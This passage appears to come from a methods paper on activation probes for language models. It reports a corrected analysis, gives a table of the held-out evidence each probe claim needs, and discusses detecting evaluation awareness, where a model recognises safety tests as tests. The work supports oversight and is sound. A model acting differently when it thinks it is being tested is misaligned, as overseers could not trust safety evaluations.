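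The experimenter later found that the code had assembled some of the training replies incorrectly. Correcting this changed the difference to 0.395, which the experimenter reported as a separate check, leaving the frozen result unchanged. The test was not fully independent, because an earlier experiment had used the same model and public datasets. The interval treats the trained probes as fixed, so it does not account for how the result might vary with different training examples.

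#### Matching the evidence to the claim

A study needs only the kinds of held-out evidence that its claims require. The table gives the minimum for each of the three claims that studies often base on a probe score.

| Claim | Minimum held-out evidence | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The property can be read from the activations | a score on groups that played no part in fitting or choosing the probe, above both shuffled labels and a tuned text classifier | the best layer's score on the data that chose it |
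| It can be read at this layer rather than another | scores for all layers on the same held-out groups, an interval for the difference between layers, and a similar difference on a second dataset | the top layer in one sweep, or a gap between the best layer and the average |
| The probe will detect the property in real use | a frozen probe and threshold, tested on prompts from the intended use, with matched negatives and enough harmless prompts to measure false alarms | a high AUROC on new examples of the training pairs |

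The last row is especially hard to satisfy for evaluation awareness. If a developer wants to use a probe to find out whether a safety test looks realistic to a model, the negatives should be real requests that resemble the test in subject, length and format. WildChat and similar collections consist mostly of ordinary requests, but a company could look for closer matches in its own logs. Until someone has tested the probe on such matches, if it labels a high share of safety prompts as tests, the reason could be that the model recognises them as tests, or only that they differ from everyday chat.
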